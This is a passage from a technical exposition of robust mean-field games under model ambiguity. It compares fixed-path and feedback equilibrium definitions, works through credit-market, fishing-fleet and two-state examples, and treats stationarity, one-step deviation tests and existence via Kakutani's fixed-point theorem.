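The advantage of extra risk management is 0.08. In general, it is δ − κ at the last date and (1 + M)δ − κ at every earlier date, where M is the value of holding a performing portfolio at the next date. The advantage is smaller by Mδ at the last date because there is no next date.

So every bank pays at both dates, as guessed, and nature keeps θ at the bottom of its interval. Together these move the share from 0.5 to 0.3, which is the path the banks took as given, so all three conditions hold. The guaranteed reward is 1.80 for a bank whose portfolio performs at the start and 0.80 for one whose portfolio is impaired, with an average of 1.30.

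The guess was easy because the advantage of extra risk management does not depend on m or h. The banks would act the same way for any path and any interval width, provided the probabilities stay between zero and one. We can therefore find the policy first and then compute the path from it. In the fleet, whether to cross depends on where the others will be, so we have to find the policy and the path together.

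### One kernel, two parts

In equilibrium, the share of performing portfolios falls to the lowest value that the ambiguity set allows. If θ were at the midpoint of its interval, the banks would behave the same way and the share would be 0.4. At the top of the interval, the share would stay at 0.5. After the next renewal, the share is 0.24 in the worst case, 0.37 at the midpoint and 0.50 at the top. The gap between the worst case and the midpoint widens because a market with fewer performing portfolios has a lower interval for θ at the next date.

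The equilibrium path is therefore closer to a stress scenario than to an ordinary forecast. The value 0.3 describes the outcome if what the banks fear happens to all of them at once. A regulator who took it as a prediction would be treating the edge of the ambiguity set as the best estimate.

The definition uses the worst-case kernel twice: each bank evaluates its own portfolio under it, and every other bank is assumed to move according to it. Only the first use comes from the maxmin rule. The second comes from the consistency condition, which has to specify how the population moves and uses the same kernel to do so. As a result, at date 0, a bank that pays for risk management thinks that θ could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, yet it is sure that exactly 30% of all portfolios will perform at the next date. This combination is odd because, in a very large market where all banks face the same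 θ, the share of portfolios that perform equals θ.

For the banks, the second part makes little difference. If there is no ambiguity and θ is known to be at the midpoint, the average reward is 1.63. If each bank fears the bottom of the interval for itself but expects the market to move according to the midpoint, its guaranteed reward is 1.33 on average. If it expects the bottom of the interval for the market too, its guaranteed reward falls to 1.30 on average. The policy is the same in all three cases.

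In the fleet example, the second part reverses the effect of caution. The table starts from 0.65, the best estimate from the log, then shows what happens when fear affects only the skipper's own calculation and when it also affects the fleet.

| Chance that a skipper uses for the own boat | Chance that moves the fleet | Share expected at the far ground | Share of skippers who try |
|---|---|---|---|
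| 0.65 | 0.65 | 38% | 58% |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 34% | 52% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 34% | 68% |

When skippers fear only for their own boats, the share who try to cross falls from 58% to 52%. If they also assume that half of everyone else's crossings fail, more of them have to try for the far ground to hold 34% of the fleet. The share who try then rises to 68%, above the 58% without ambiguity, so an observer who didn't know the equilibrium concept might wrongly think the skippers were reckless.

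Other models keep the two parts separate. *Beyond Nominal Equilibria* (Jeloka, Ganguly and Tsiotras, 2026) studies games with several populations, such as trading algorithms and human investors in the same market. The transition kernels are known, but each population is uncertain how the others will behave. It begins with a nominal path for the others, generated by their policies and the kernels. It then considers every path they could follow from the same starting point that stays within a total-variation distance ε of the nominal path at every date, and maximises its expected reward against the worst of these. The worst-case path is used only in this evaluation, and the nominal path still describes how the populations evolve.

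That solution relies on the known kernels, which determine how the populations move. When the kernel itself is ambiguous, a modeller who wanted to separate the two parts would have to specify one kernel for the population as well as the set of kernels that agents guard against, whereas the fixed-path definition needs only the set. If the set is a ball around an estimate, the estimate is the obvious choice for the population's kernel. An interval like that of the banks doesn't specify one, although its midpoint is a natural choice.

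### A population that never changes

A stationary equilibrium looks at the long run instead of a path with a beginning and an end. The idea is older than mean-field games: Ferrari and Tzouanas, in *Stationary Mean-Field Games of Singular Control under Knightian Uncertainty*, trace it to economic work of the 1980s on games with a continuum of players. Wang combines it with ambiguity in discrete time. The path shrinks to a single distribution μ, which stays the same for ever, and the agent's first state has this distribution too. With a discount factor γ below one, the expected reward is

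G(μ, π, p) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, μ) ], t = 0, 1, 2, …

A stationary robust equilibrium is a triple of a distribution μ\*, a policy π\* and a kernel p\*, none of which changes over time, such that:

- Robust optimality: π\* maximises the minimum of G(μ\*, π, p) over all admissible kernels p.
- Worst case: p\* attains this minimum against π\*.
- Stationarity: μ\*(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ μ\*(s) π\*(a | s) p\*(s′ | s, a, μ\*) for every state s′.

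Wang describes the equilibrium as a balance among three players who control the policy, the population and the environment. The player who controls the environment could change the kernel from date to date or in response to past events, but Wang shows that some fixed kernel is as bad for the agent as any that changes.

The definition does not require π\* to be the best policy against p\*. It still excludes a population that sits at port C and passes up the reward of 1, because the agent's initial state has the same distribution as everyone else's. A mistake in any state the population occupies therefore lowers the agent's guaranteed reward, so the policy is not robustly optimal.

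The credit market has a stationary equilibrium of this kind. Nature still keeps θ at the bottom of its interval, and the net advantage of extra risk management is now (1 + γM)δ − κ at every date, which is 0.075 for γ = 0.9. The share of performing portfolios must stay constant, so m = 0.15 + 0.3m, which gives m ≈ 0.214. If θ were at the midpoint of its interval, the long-run share would be 0.357. The gap between the two shares grows from 0.1 after the first renewal to 0.143 in the long run, because a lower share at one date lowers the share at the next.

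Stationarity simplifies the problem by replacing the sequence of distributions with a single one and using the same policy at every date. Nothing depends on how close the end is, whereas in the two-date market the advantage of extra risk management dropped from 0.08 to 0.03 only because the game was about to end. The modeller also no longer has to supply a starting distribution, since it is part of the solution.

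But this also means that the modeller cannot choose one. A credit market in which half the portfolios perform today is not in a stationary equilibrium, so a regulator cannot use the definition to predict how that share will decline. In the finite-horizon equilibrium, with a long enough horizon, the share falls from 0.5 to 0.3, 0.24 and 0.222, and approaches 0.214. The stationary definition gives only this limit. It also excludes deadlines, seasonal changes in rewards or ambiguity sets, and populations that keep cycling.

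Holding the population fixed is a stronger assumption here than with two dates. Suppose nature considers the midpoint kernel when the share of performing portfolios is 0.214. If that kernel applied to all the banks, the share would rise to 0.314 at the next date and continue towards 0.357, but the agent evaluates the kernel as if the share stayed at 0.214 for ever. In the two-date market, this mismatch could affect only the last decision.

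The worst-case kernel keeps its double role in the stationary game and in continuous time. In an example by Ferrari and Tzouanas, firms extract a natural resource, and each firm's profit depends on the others only through a price index. An equilibrium is again a triple of an extraction policy, a worst-case probability law and a value of the index. The index has to match the long-run distribution of the resource under that same worst-case law, so every firm's resource is assumed to follow the law that is worst for a single firm.

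## What is an equilibrium when nature's choice also moves the population?

Under the fixed-path definition, agents who consider a different kernel apply it only to themselves. In the game Liang and colleagues presented in January 2026, any kernel that an agent considers also moves everyone else. We can call theirs the feedback definition, because agents respond to the population distribution they observe instead of one they assumed in advance.

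### One kernel for everyone

The game has finitely many states and an infinite horizon. Actions come from a closed and bounded set, which can be a continuum, such as all effort levels from 0 to 1. One agent follows a policy π′, and all the others follow π.

At each date, everyone sees the current population distribution μ. Nature picks a kernel from a set 𝒫(μ), which means a whole table with a row p(· | s, a) for each state and action. The agent moves according to the row for its own state and action. The others move according to the same table, so the next distribution is

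μ⁺(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ μ(s) π(a | s, μ) p(s′ | s, a).

At the next date nature picks again, this time from 𝒫(μ⁺). The agent's own policy π′ does not appear in the formula.

A table belongs to 𝒫(μ) if each row lies in the ambiguity set for its state and action, and if the distance between any two rows is at most L times the distance between their state-action pairs. Liang and colleagues set the distance between any two different states to 1, so no two rows can be more than 1 apart. If L is at least 1, the second condition therefore only restricts how much rows can differ between actions in the same state.

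The link matters to an agent who is thinking of deviating. Suppose actions are numbers between 0 and 1, the chance of success lies within 0.2 of the action, and L is 1. The others choose 0.30, and our agent considers 0.35. If nature could set the two rows separately, it could give the others a 50% chance and our agent a 15% chance. Under the condition, the two chances can differ by at most five percentage points, so nature cannot give our agent a much lower chance than the others when it acts almost as they do.

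### Why agents have to watch the population

Liang and colleagues call the population path stochastic, but not in the usual sense, since nobody assigns probabilities to nature's choices. As they note, the common policy and the sequence of kernels together determine the path completely. The agents face a set of possible paths, one for each sequence of kernels. When half the fleet tries to cross, anything from 25% to 40% of the boats may arrive, and the model gives no probabilities within that range.

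The population's path is random in the ordinary sense when a shock with known probabilities hits everyone at once. *Mean field games with common noise* (2014) explains that the effect of such a shock does not average out, so the path stays random however large the population, whereas without one the law of large numbers makes the limiting path deterministic. An agent in such a game averages over the possible paths, while an agent in the game of Liang and colleagues judges each policy by its least favourable path.

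In both games, the best action can depend on what the others have actually done. Suppose that a skipper who is still at the near ground at noon can pay 3 for a tow to the far ground. If 25% of the fleet has arrived there, the tow raises the catch from 2.5 to 7.5 and is worth its price. If 40% has arrived, the tow raises the catch only from 4 to 6, so the skipper should stay. A plan that depends only on the date and the boat's own position was good enough with a known kernel, but here it gets one of these cases wrong.

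Policies therefore take the form π(a | s, μ), where μ is the observed population distribution. Agents have to see the whole distribution at every date, which for a bank would mean having up-to-date figures on all other banks' loans. They also need a plan for every distribution that might occur, and a distribution over ten states has nine continuous coordinates.

The same complication arises in games with common noise, where the distribution becomes a state variable in each agent's problem. Moll and Ryzhik (2025), in *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations*, avoid it by dropping the assumption that agents forecast correctly. In one of their models, agents learn adaptively, and the equations become much simpler. Liang and colleagues keep the full dependence on the distribution, so their agents must plan very well even though they may not know the kernel.

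### What a policy guarantees

With a discount factor γ below one, the guaranteed value of π′ when everyone else uses π is

V(s, μ; π′, π) = min over kernel sequences of E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, μₜ) ], t = 0, 1, 2, …,

where the agent starts in state s and the population at μ. Liang and colleagues reduce this minimum over infinitely many kernels to one kernel at a time:

V(s, μ; π′, π) = min over p in 𝒫(μ) of Σₐ π′(a | s, μ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′, μ) + γV(s′, μ⁺; π′, π) ].

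In the corresponding equation for Wang's game, the same distribution appears on both sides. Here the future value depends on μ⁺, which depends on the kernel under consideration. A kernel can therefore lower the agent's value through the agent's own next state or through everyone else's, and the two effects may conflict. A poor wind makes a skipper less likely to get across, but it leaves the far ground emptier for one who does.

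For given policies, only one bounded function satisfies the recursion, for the same reason as in Wang's game. If d is the largest gap between two solutions, discounting gives d ≤ γd, so d = 0. Here d must be taken over all pairs of policies, as well as all states and distributions, because a policy may change with the date. The V on the right of the recursion is therefore evaluated at the policies from the second date on, which may differ from the original ones.

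The minimum over p comes before the sum over actions, so nature chooses p knowing the agent's odds of each action but not which action is drawn. This can make randomising worthwhile. Suppose the other boats drift, and an unknown current will leave between 30% and 70% of them at the far ground, while our skipper can steer to either ground with certainty. If the skipper goes to the near ground, the worst case is that only 30% of the fleet is at the far ground. If the skipper goes to the far ground, the worst case is 70%. The catch is 3 in both cases. A skipper who tosses a coin between the two grounds expects 5x + 5(1 − x) = 5, whatever the share x at the far ground. This is the hedge from Ellsberg's urns, and it was of no use to an agent who took the population's path as fixed.

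The hedge fails if the skipper tosses the coin the evening before and anchors at the chosen ground. In the recursion, nature's choice of current can then depend on where the boat is, so the guarantee drops back to 3. Liang and colleagues state that nature's choice may depend on the agent's own state as well as on the distribution. Their first formula, which takes a minimum over sequences of kernels, agrees with the recursion only on this reading. If nature had to fix the whole sequence in advance, the skipper at anchor could still expect 5, and the recursion would give only a lower bound.

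A single decision maker with an sa-rectangular set does not have this problem. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* shows that the recursion then holds whether nature responds to the full history or keeps one transition table throughout. In a population, it matters which of these nature does, because the rows that are worst for the agent's own transitions also govern everyone else's.

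It also makes the agents more pessimistic than they would be if they all faced the same unknown law. Skippers anchored at the two grounds fear opposite currents on the same day, although only one current can occur, because each guards against a current that depends on the position of their own boat.

### The equilibrium and a one-step test

A policy π\* is a stationary equilibrium if no agent can do better while everyone else uses it:

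V(s, μ; π\*, π\*) ≥ V(s, μ; π′, π\*) for every policy π′, every state s and every distribution μ.

"Stationary" refers to the policy, which is the same rule at every date. The population keeps moving, unlike in Wang's stationary equilibrium. The alternatives π′ may change from date to date. The paper also describes a version with a last date, in which the equilibrium policy varies over time and the recursion runs backward.

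The definition contains neither a path nor a kernel. Langner and colleagues see this as the main difference from their own game, in which the agent's problem prescribes the path. A feedback equilibrium gives the agents' actions at every distribution, but forecasting the population requires supplying a kernel. Leaving the kernel out of the definition avoids the double role that the worst-case kernel has in the fixed-path definition. A worst-case path would be hard to define for a feedback equilibrium anyway, since the worst path may differ for agents in different states.

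Checking the definition directly requires comparing π\* with policies that depart from it at any number of dates. Liang and colleagues prove that it is enough to check departures at the first date. Say that π\* passes the one-step test with tolerance ε if nobody, in any state and at any distribution, can gain more than ε by acting differently now and returning to π\* from the next date on. Every ε-equilibrium passes, since a one-step departure is one of the deviations the definition already covers. Conversely, a policy that passes is a 2ε/(1 − γ)-equilibrium.

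The proof first considers deviations that last k dates, and shows that they gain at most

ε(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵏ⁻¹).

For k = 1, the bound is the test itself. Suppose it holds for k dates, and take a deviation that lasts k + 1. From the second date on, this is a deviation of k dates, so it gains at most the amount above, wherever the agent and the population have ended up. Returning to π\* at that point would therefore lose the agent at most γ times this amount, seen from today. The one-step deviation that remains gains at most ε. Adding the two bounds gives the same formula with one more term.

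The sum stays below ε/(1 − γ) however long the deviation lasts. For deviations that never end, let C be the largest possible reward in absolute value. The agent's actions from date k onward can change the total by at most 2Cγᵏ/(1 − γ), which is below ε for large k. The gain is then at most ε/(1 − γ) + ε, which is no more than 2ε/(1 − γ).

The factor of 2 in the paper's bound is unnecessary. A larger k makes the contribution of the distant future as small as we like, so no deviation gains more than ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the paper's bound is 0.2 and the tighter bound is 0.1. With ε = 0, both are zero, so a policy that passes the test exactly is an exact equilibrium.

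The test must hold at every distribution, even those that seem unlikely, because the proof applies it wherever nature may have sent the population. A policy that works well only near the expected path can therefore fail.

### A two-state game with an exact solution

Liang and colleagues have no general proof that a mean-field equilibrium exists, but they construct a game in which they can write one down. Let m be the share of the population in state 2, which nobody ever leaves. An agent in state 1 who exerts effort a, between 0 and 1, moves to state 2 with a probability that lies within R of a. In either state, the reward at each date is

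ma − a²/2,

so effort costs more the higher it is, and pays more when a larger share of the population is in state 2.

The equilibrium policy is a = m. The agent's own state does not affect its rewards, and its effort cannot change m, so it only needs to maximise the current reward. That reward is m²/2 at a = m, and any other effort lowers it by (a − m)²/2. This is true at every date, under every kernel and whatever the others do. Any policy that ever chooses a different effort therefore fails the one-step test, so the equilibrium is unique.

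The paper's argument is longer. It starts from the guess that the value does not depend on the agent's state, and derives the policy from that. This alone does not rule out other equilibria where the guess is false, but the direct argument does. The direct argument also works for any discount factor, whereas the paper assumes γ(2 + R) = 1, which is needed only to give the value a simple formula.

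The game also shows that the bound ε/(1 − γ) cannot be improved. A policy whose effort is always 0.1 away from m passes the one-step test with a tolerance of 0.005. An agent who switches permanently to a = m gains 0.005 at every date, whatever nature does, for a total discounted gain of exactly 0.005/(1 − γ).

What makes the game so easy also limits it as an illustration. Since agents don't care about their own next state, the link between one agent's luck and everyone else's never comes into play. Ambiguity matters only because it affects how fast the share m grows. If everyone chooses a = m, agents in state 1 move with some probability p between m − R and m + R (cut off at 0 and 1), and the next share is

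m⁺ = m + (1 − m)p.

The lowest p gives the lowest next share, and a lower share at one date also lowers the minimum at the next. Choosing the lowest p every time therefore keeps the share as low as possible at all later dates. Rewards rise with the share, so this is the worst case. The guaranteed value is

V(m) = m/(2γ) − R/(2(1 − γ)) if m is above R, and

V(m) = m²/(2(1 − γ)) if m is at most R.

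If R = 0.2, then γ = 1/2.2 ≈ 0.455 and the first formula becomes V(m) = 1.1m − 0.183. At a starting share of m = 0.3, the guaranteed value is about 0.147. One step of the recursion confirms this. The current reward is 0.3²/2 = 0.045. In the worst case, a tenth of the agents in state 1 move, so the next share is 0.3 + 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.37. The value there is 1.1 · 0.37 − 0.183 ≈ 0.224, and 0.045 + 0.224/2.2 is again about 0.147.

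The table compares this worst case with the nominal kernel, under which the probability of moving equals the effort, and with the best case.

| Probability of moving to state 2 | Share in state 2 at dates 0 to 4 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.30, 0.37, 0.48, 0.62, 0.78 | 0.147 |
| Nominal | 0.30, 0.51, 0.76, 0.94, 1.00 | 0.244 |
| Highest | 0.30, 0.65, 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.320 |

If the agents knew that the nominal kernel applied, their value would be 0.244, so ambiguity lowers the value they can count on by 40%. It does not change their policy, because no individual can do anything about the danger. At a share of 0.3, they choose an effort of 0.3 with or without ambiguity.

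But the agents do have to watch the population. At date 1 the best effort is 0.37 in the first row of the table, 0.51 in the second and 0.65 in the third. An agent who committed to 0.37 in advance and then found 65% of the population in state 2 would earn 0.172 at that date instead of 0.211.

Ambiguity harms the agents more when the share starts at or below R, because nature can then set the probability of moving to zero and the share never grows. When the share starts at 0.15, the agents are guaranteed only 0.021, compared with 0.113 under the nominal kernel.

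If all agents raised their effort from 0.3 to 0.5 at the first date only, the share would reach at least 0.51 instead of 0.37, and the guaranteed value would rise from 0.147 to 0.197. But one agent's effort does not move the share, so each would gain by going back to 0.3. The low guarantee is therefore partly due to free riding, which would exist even without ambiguity.

The population's movement also gives agents evidence about the transition probability, but they do not apply it to later dates. If the share rises from 0.30 to 0.51, they can infer that the probability of moving was 0.30, its nominal value. They still assume that the probability could be at the bottom of its interval from then on, so they value a share of 0.51 at 0.378, although it would be worth 0.439 if the nominal kernel continued to apply.

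This follows from letting nature choose afresh at each date, which also makes the recursion possible. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* links the existence of such recursions to the decision maker's inability to learn about nature. A lone agent may need hundreds of observations to learn one row of the kernel, so it loses little by ignoring the evidence from a few dates. In a very large population, observing the new distribution once can be as informative as a huge experiment. If the gap between effort and the probability of moving were constant in this game, the agents would learn it after a single date and no ambiguity would remain.

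## Why do the two definitions give different answers?

The two definitions can lead to different policies for the same game and the same ambiguity set. Liang and colleagues show this with a one-period game in which each agent acts once and collects a final payment at the next date.

### One game, two answers

The example reuses their game in which an agent in state 1 moves permanently to state 2 with a probability that lies within R of its effort a. Here R is 0.2 and the discount factor is 0.9. Since 30% of the population starts in state 2, effort a brings an immediate reward of 0.3a − a²/2. The example adds a final reward of m²/2 for any agent still in state 1 at the next date, where m is the share of the population in state 2 by then. Agents in state 1 therefore want to stay there while as many others as possible leave.

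Under the fixed-path definition, an agent takes m as given. Nature can then hurt the agent only by making it more likely to leave, so it sets the probability of leaving to a + 0.2. The agent maximises

0.3a − a²/2 + 0.45m²(0.8 − a),

which gives a = 0.3 − 0.45m². In equilibrium everyone else in state 1 leaves with the same probability, so m = 0.3 + 0.7(a + 0.2). The only solution is a = 0.1621 and m = 0.5535, and the agent counts on a total reward of 0.1234.

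Liang and colleagues then evaluate the same effort under the feedback definition, where nature's choice applies to everyone. The probability of leaving can be anything from 0 to 0.3621. If it is 0.3621, the agent has a 64% chance of receiving 0.153, or 0.098 on average. If it is 0, the agent is certain to be paid, but nobody else leaves either, so m stays at 0.30 and the payment is only 0.045. Nature therefore chooses 0, and the guaranteed total is 0.0760.

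Suppose one agent raises its effort to 0.26 while the others stay at 0.1621. Its immediate reward rises from 0.035 to 0.044. Because similar actions must have similar transition probabilities, nature can make this agent's probability of leaving at most 0.0979 higher than the others'. It keeps the others' probability at 0 and sets this agent's to 0.0979, which lowers the discounted payment from 0.041 to 0.037. The guaranteed total is now 0.0807, about 6% more than before, so an effort of 0.1621 is not an equilibrium under the feedback definition.

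### Why nature changes its mind

With the population path held fixed, the worst case for an agent is a higher probability of leaving state 1. When the change in probability also moves the population, the worst case is a lower probability, because the agent does worst when the others stay where they are. The worst-case kernel of the fixed-path equilibrium is therefore the best one for these agents if it applies to all of them. Their total reward rises steadily with the common probability of leaving, from 0.0760 at 0 to 0.1234 at 0.3621. A reward of 0.1234 is therefore not guaranteed if all agents share one unknown law.

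Other games have no such conflict. If a fixed-path equilibrium has policy π\* and worst-case kernel p\*, and p\* is still the worst kernel for an agent using π\* when the kernel moves the whole population, then no agent can improve its guarantee by deviating from π\* at the given starting distribution. Under p\* the population follows the equilibrium path, and along that path π\* is the best policy against p\*. A deviating agent therefore earns no more under p\* than it would with π\*, and its guarantee cannot exceed what it earns under p\*.

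The credit market meets this condition because a low chance of a performing portfolio hurts a bank both directly and through the market. The fleet also meets it. If 68% of skippers try to cross, a skipper who follows the same policy expects 3.40 when the chance of success is 0.50 and 3.87 when it is 0.80. The poor wind is still the worst case, so both definitions accept the policy. Langner and colleagues assume a related condition when they apply their equilibrium to finite populations, where the same kernel applies to every agent.

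The example also depends on the link between similar actions. Without it, nature could keep the others at 0 and give the agent who chose 0.26 a 46% chance of leaving. That agent's guarantee would fall to 0.0661, and no other deviation would do better. 0.1621 would then count as an equilibrium, but only because nature could impose a large penalty for even a tiny change in effort.

Liang and colleagues do not say which efforts are equilibria of this game under their definition. At a starting share of 30%, every effort from about 0.25 to 0.38 is an equilibrium, and no other single effort is. If everyone chooses an effort w in this range, nature sets their probability of leaving to w − 0.2. If an agent raises or lowers its effort from w, nature can make that agent more likely to leave, and this loss outweighs any gain in the immediate reward.

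If the probability of leaving were known to equal the effort, the equilibrium effort would be 0.21. Ambiguity lowers it to 0.16 under the fixed-path definition and raises it to at least 0.25 under the feedback definition. Agents who expect a large share in state 2 work less to protect their chance of a large payment, while agents who fear a small share have less to protect, so they work more.

### The charges and the reply

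Liang and colleagues also object more generally to the fixed-path definition. They argue that its agents commit in advance to a policy that cannot respond if the population takes another path, and they suspect that this makes the equilibrium time-inconsistent. They also doubt that the equilibrium reflects individual incentives, because agents evaluate a policy along an assumed path instead of by the outcomes it could have.

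In their November 2026 revision, Langner and colleagues reply that their approach agrees with the standard theory, which also fixes the path first and requires consistency only in equilibrium. They do not discuss the one-period example.

The standard theory holds the population path fixed because no single agent can move it. Under ambiguity, this reasoning still applies when an agent compares two policies, but not when nature compares two kernels, because a kernel that applies to everyone does move the population. The doubt about incentives is therefore justified if the agents share one unknown law. If each agent faces a separate law, nature can change one agent's law without moving the others, so holding the path fixed is appropriate.

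The time-inconsistency objection is weaker. In *On Time-Inconsistency in Mean Field Games*, Bayraktar and Wang (2023) use the term in its usual sense, that a policy an agent finds optimal today is no longer optimal for that agent tomorrow. This can happen when agents do not discount the future at a constant rate. Bayraktar and Wang define an equilibrium for such agents, in a model without ambiguity, by requiring that no agent gain by changing action at any date. They call this equilibrium time-consistent within the mean-field game, where the population's path is deterministic and one agent's choices don't affect it.

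The fixed-path equilibrium passes the same test along its own path, since the backward recursion picks the best action at every date. A one-period example cannot show otherwise, because agents have no later date at which to reconsider. The agent who gains by choosing 0.26 does so at the start, when the population exactly matches the equilibrium path. The example therefore shows that the two definitions evaluate the same policy differently, but it is not evidence that agents change their minds.

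Precommitment is a fairer complaint, although it also applies to standard games once the population is finite. Bayraktar and Wang point out that the usual approximation results assume agents' initial states are drawn at random and everyone sticks to the policy whatever the draw. In their example, agents choose an effort a between 0 and 1 and earn 1 − |xa − ¼| at the first date, where x is the share of agents in the second of two states. In one equilibrium, half the agents are in each state and agents choose an effort of ½. If the draw puts only a quarter of them in the second state, an effort of ½ earns 0.875 while an effort of 1 earns 1, so a thoughtful agent would abandon the policy.

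With a hundred agents, the chance of exactly this draw is about one in five million, and it is smaller in larger populations. But the effect of a common unknown law on the population does not shrink as the number of agents grows. The population leaves the expected path whenever the true law moves it differently from the worst-case kernel, which will be most of the time.

A trading model of Langner and colleagues illustrates what an agent loses by not responding. Each agent either holds an asset or does not, and 10% hold it at the start. At each of two dates, an agent who ends up with the asset earns 1000 − 2000m, where m is the share of agents who held it before trading. Agents can try to buy, try to sell or do nothing. Trying to buy or sell costs 50, even if the agent's holdings stay the same. Under the nominal kernel, an agent without the asset who does nothing still acquires it by accident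 with probability 0.1, while one who pays to sell is certain not to acquire it. Nature can shift every probability by up to 0.25 (one of several radii in the paper).

In the fixed-path equilibrium, everyone tries to hold the asset at the first date, and in the worst case 69% succeed. Holding it through the second date then loses 374. Agents without the asset do nothing, because paying 50 to stay out would lower their expected loss by only 0.1 · 374, or about 37. But if the nominal kernel is the true one, 94% hold the asset after the first date, and holding it through the second loses 874. Paying 50 would then lower the expected loss by about 87, so an agent who could see the market would pay, while one who follows the equilibrium policy does nothing and is about 37 worse off on average.

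### What each definition predicts

The path in a fixed-path equilibrium is correct only if the true law produces it, while a feedback equilibrium does not fix the path in advance. The table applies three possible laws to the one-period game. For each law, it shows the final share in state 2 and the total reward of an agent who starts in state 1, first for the fixed-path effort and then for an effort of 0.25, which is close to the lowest feedback equilibrium.

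| Probability of leaving state 1 | Share, effort 0.162 | Reward, effort 0.162 | Share, effort 0.25 | Reward, effort 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 30.0% | 0.076 | 33.5% | 0.092 |
| Equal to effort | 41.3% | 0.100 | 47.5% | 0.120 |
| Highest | 55.3% | 0.123 | 61.5% | 0.137 |

The fixed-path equilibrium predicts a share of 55.3%, which is 14 percentage points too high if the probability of leaving equals the effort. A feedback equilibrium with an effort of 0.25 implies only that the share will be between 33.5% and 61.5%, which is correct under every admissible law but much less precise. The higher rewards in the last column come partly from the larger share in state 2, which no single agent can bring about, so they do not prove that 0.25 is the better choice for an individual.

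Delarue and Lavigne (2026), in *Robust mean-field games under entropy-based uncertainty*, defend using nature's law for the population. In their game, nature can reweight random outcomes in any way but incurs a penalty for moving away from a reference law. They call an equilibrium consistent if the population follows the law that nature picks, and inconsistent if it follows the reference law. In the inconsistent case, agents allow for bad luck in their own outcomes but not in the population's.

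This is a reasonable demand on what agents believe, but it does not make the path a good forecast. If the reference law is the best available estimate, the equilibrium that Delarue and Lavigne call inconsistent may well predict the population better. Their notion of consistency doesn't resolve the conflict in the one-period game either. In their game too, the population stays fixed while nature looks for the worst law, so the agent and the population follow the same law only once nature has chosen.

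### Which definition suits an application

The choice of definition depends on whether the agents share one unknown law and, separately, on whether they can observe the population. In the one-period game, the definitions disagree even though nobody can respond to a new distribution, because the shared law affects everyone. The skippers who can pay for a tow at noon, however, do need to observe the fleet.

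If the unknown is specific to each agent, such as the condition of a boat's own engine, it makes sense to hold the population fixed while nature minimises. But there is then little reason to expect every agent to meet its worst case at once, so the population should move according to an average law. This requires separating the worst case an agent plans for from the forecast of the population, as Jeloka and colleagues do.

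The feedback definition fits better when the unknown is common to all agents and they can see the aggregate. In an epidemic with daily case counts, for example, nobody knows how contagious the disease is, but the same value applies to everyone, and people can adjust as the counts come in.

Many applications lie between these cases. Banks may share an unknown default rate but learn about each other's loans only months later. Their policies can then depend only on the date and their own state, as in the fixed-path definition, but the default rate still affects the whole market. A modeller can compute the fixed-path equilibrium and then search again for the worst kernel, applying it to every bank. If no admissible kernel brings a bank's reward below the value computed along the fixed path, the guarantee holds and no bank can improve on it by deviating. In the one-period game, the policy fails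 this check because a zero probability of leaving lowers the reward from 0.1234 to 0.0760.

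## Does an equilibrium always exist, and can there be several?

The fleet, the credit market and the one-period game all had equilibria that a short calculation could find, but some games have no equilibrium. The population's path determines which actions are best and which kernel is worst, and in equilibrium those actions and that kernel must together reproduce the path. There may be no path that meets this condition, even in a game where agents have no choice of action.

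### A game without choices

All agents start in the same state and have only one action. At the next date, each agent is in state 1 with a probability p that nature picks between 0.2 and 0.8, and otherwise in state 0. The payoff is 0 in state 0 and m − ½ in state 1, where m is the share of the population that ends up in state 1, so agents in state 1 do better when more agents are there.

Under the fixed-path definition, agents take m as given. If m is above ½, state 1 has a positive payoff, so the worst case for an agent is the lowest chance of getting there, p = 0.2. But if everyone has p = 0.2, then m is 0.2, which is not above ½. If m is below ½, state 1 has a negative payoff, so the worst case is p = 0.8, which would make m equal to 0.8. At m = ½, state 1 has a payoff of 0, so every p is equally bad, and p = ½ reproduces the path. The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium, and its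 value is 0.

Now suppose p must be either 0.2 or 0.8, because one of two rival models is right and nobody knows which. Nature can no longer pick ½, so no allowed p reproduces m = ½, and the game has no fixed-path equilibrium.

Both versions have an equilibrium under the feedback definition, because there is only one policy and so nobody can deviate. Nature's p now also determines m, so the policy guarantees the minimum of p(p − ½). This minimum is −0.0625, at p = 0.25, if nature can pick any p in the interval, and −0.06, at p = 0.2, if it can pick only the two values.

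### Existence when the path is fixed

Langner and colleagues prove that a fixed-path equilibrium exists for any finite horizon and any starting distribution if there are finitely many states and actions and the ambiguity sets and rewards meet a few conditions. They prove this by finding a fixed point, which is a path that is one of the paths that can result when players respond to it.

In the game without choices, for example, nature's worst choice produces a share of 0.8 for every trial value of m below ½ and 0.2 for every m above it. At m = ½, all of nature's choices are equally bad, so any share from 0.2 to 0.8 can result. The graph of these shares is two horizontal lines joined by a vertical one. The diagonal, where the share produced equals the trial share, must cross this graph, and it does so at ½. If nature has only two choices, only the end points of the vertical line remain, and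 the diagonal passes between them.

Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 theorem extends this picture to any finite number of dimensions. Let X be a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set, and let Γ assign to each point x of X a non-empty, convex subset Γ(x) of X. Suppose also that Γ has a closed graph, meaning that if xₙ converges to x, yₙ converges to y, and each yₙ belongs to Γ(xₙ), then y belongs to Γ(x). Then some x in X belongs to Γ(x).

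In the proof of Langner and colleagues, a point of X is a list ν₀, …, ν_{T−1}, where νₜ(s, a) is the share of the population that is in state s and takes action a at date t. Such a list contains both the path and the policy:

μₜ(s) = Σₐ νₜ(s, a) and πₜ(a | s) = νₜ(s, a)/μₜ(s).

For the cautious fleet, for instance, ν₀(near, cross) is 0.68 and ν₀(near, stay) is 0.32.

To find Γ(ν) for a trial list ν, run the backward recursion along the path in the list, which gives the optimal actions and the worst rows. A new list ν̃ belongs to Γ(ν) if it meets two conditions:

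- Optimality: ν̃ puts weight only on pairs (s, a) for which a is an optimal action in s.
- Consistency: ν̃₀ has the given starting distribution, and for each date t there are worst rows pₜ such that Σₐ ν̃ₜ₊₁(s′, a) = Σₛ Σₐ νₜ(s, a) pₜ(s′ | s, a) for every state s′.

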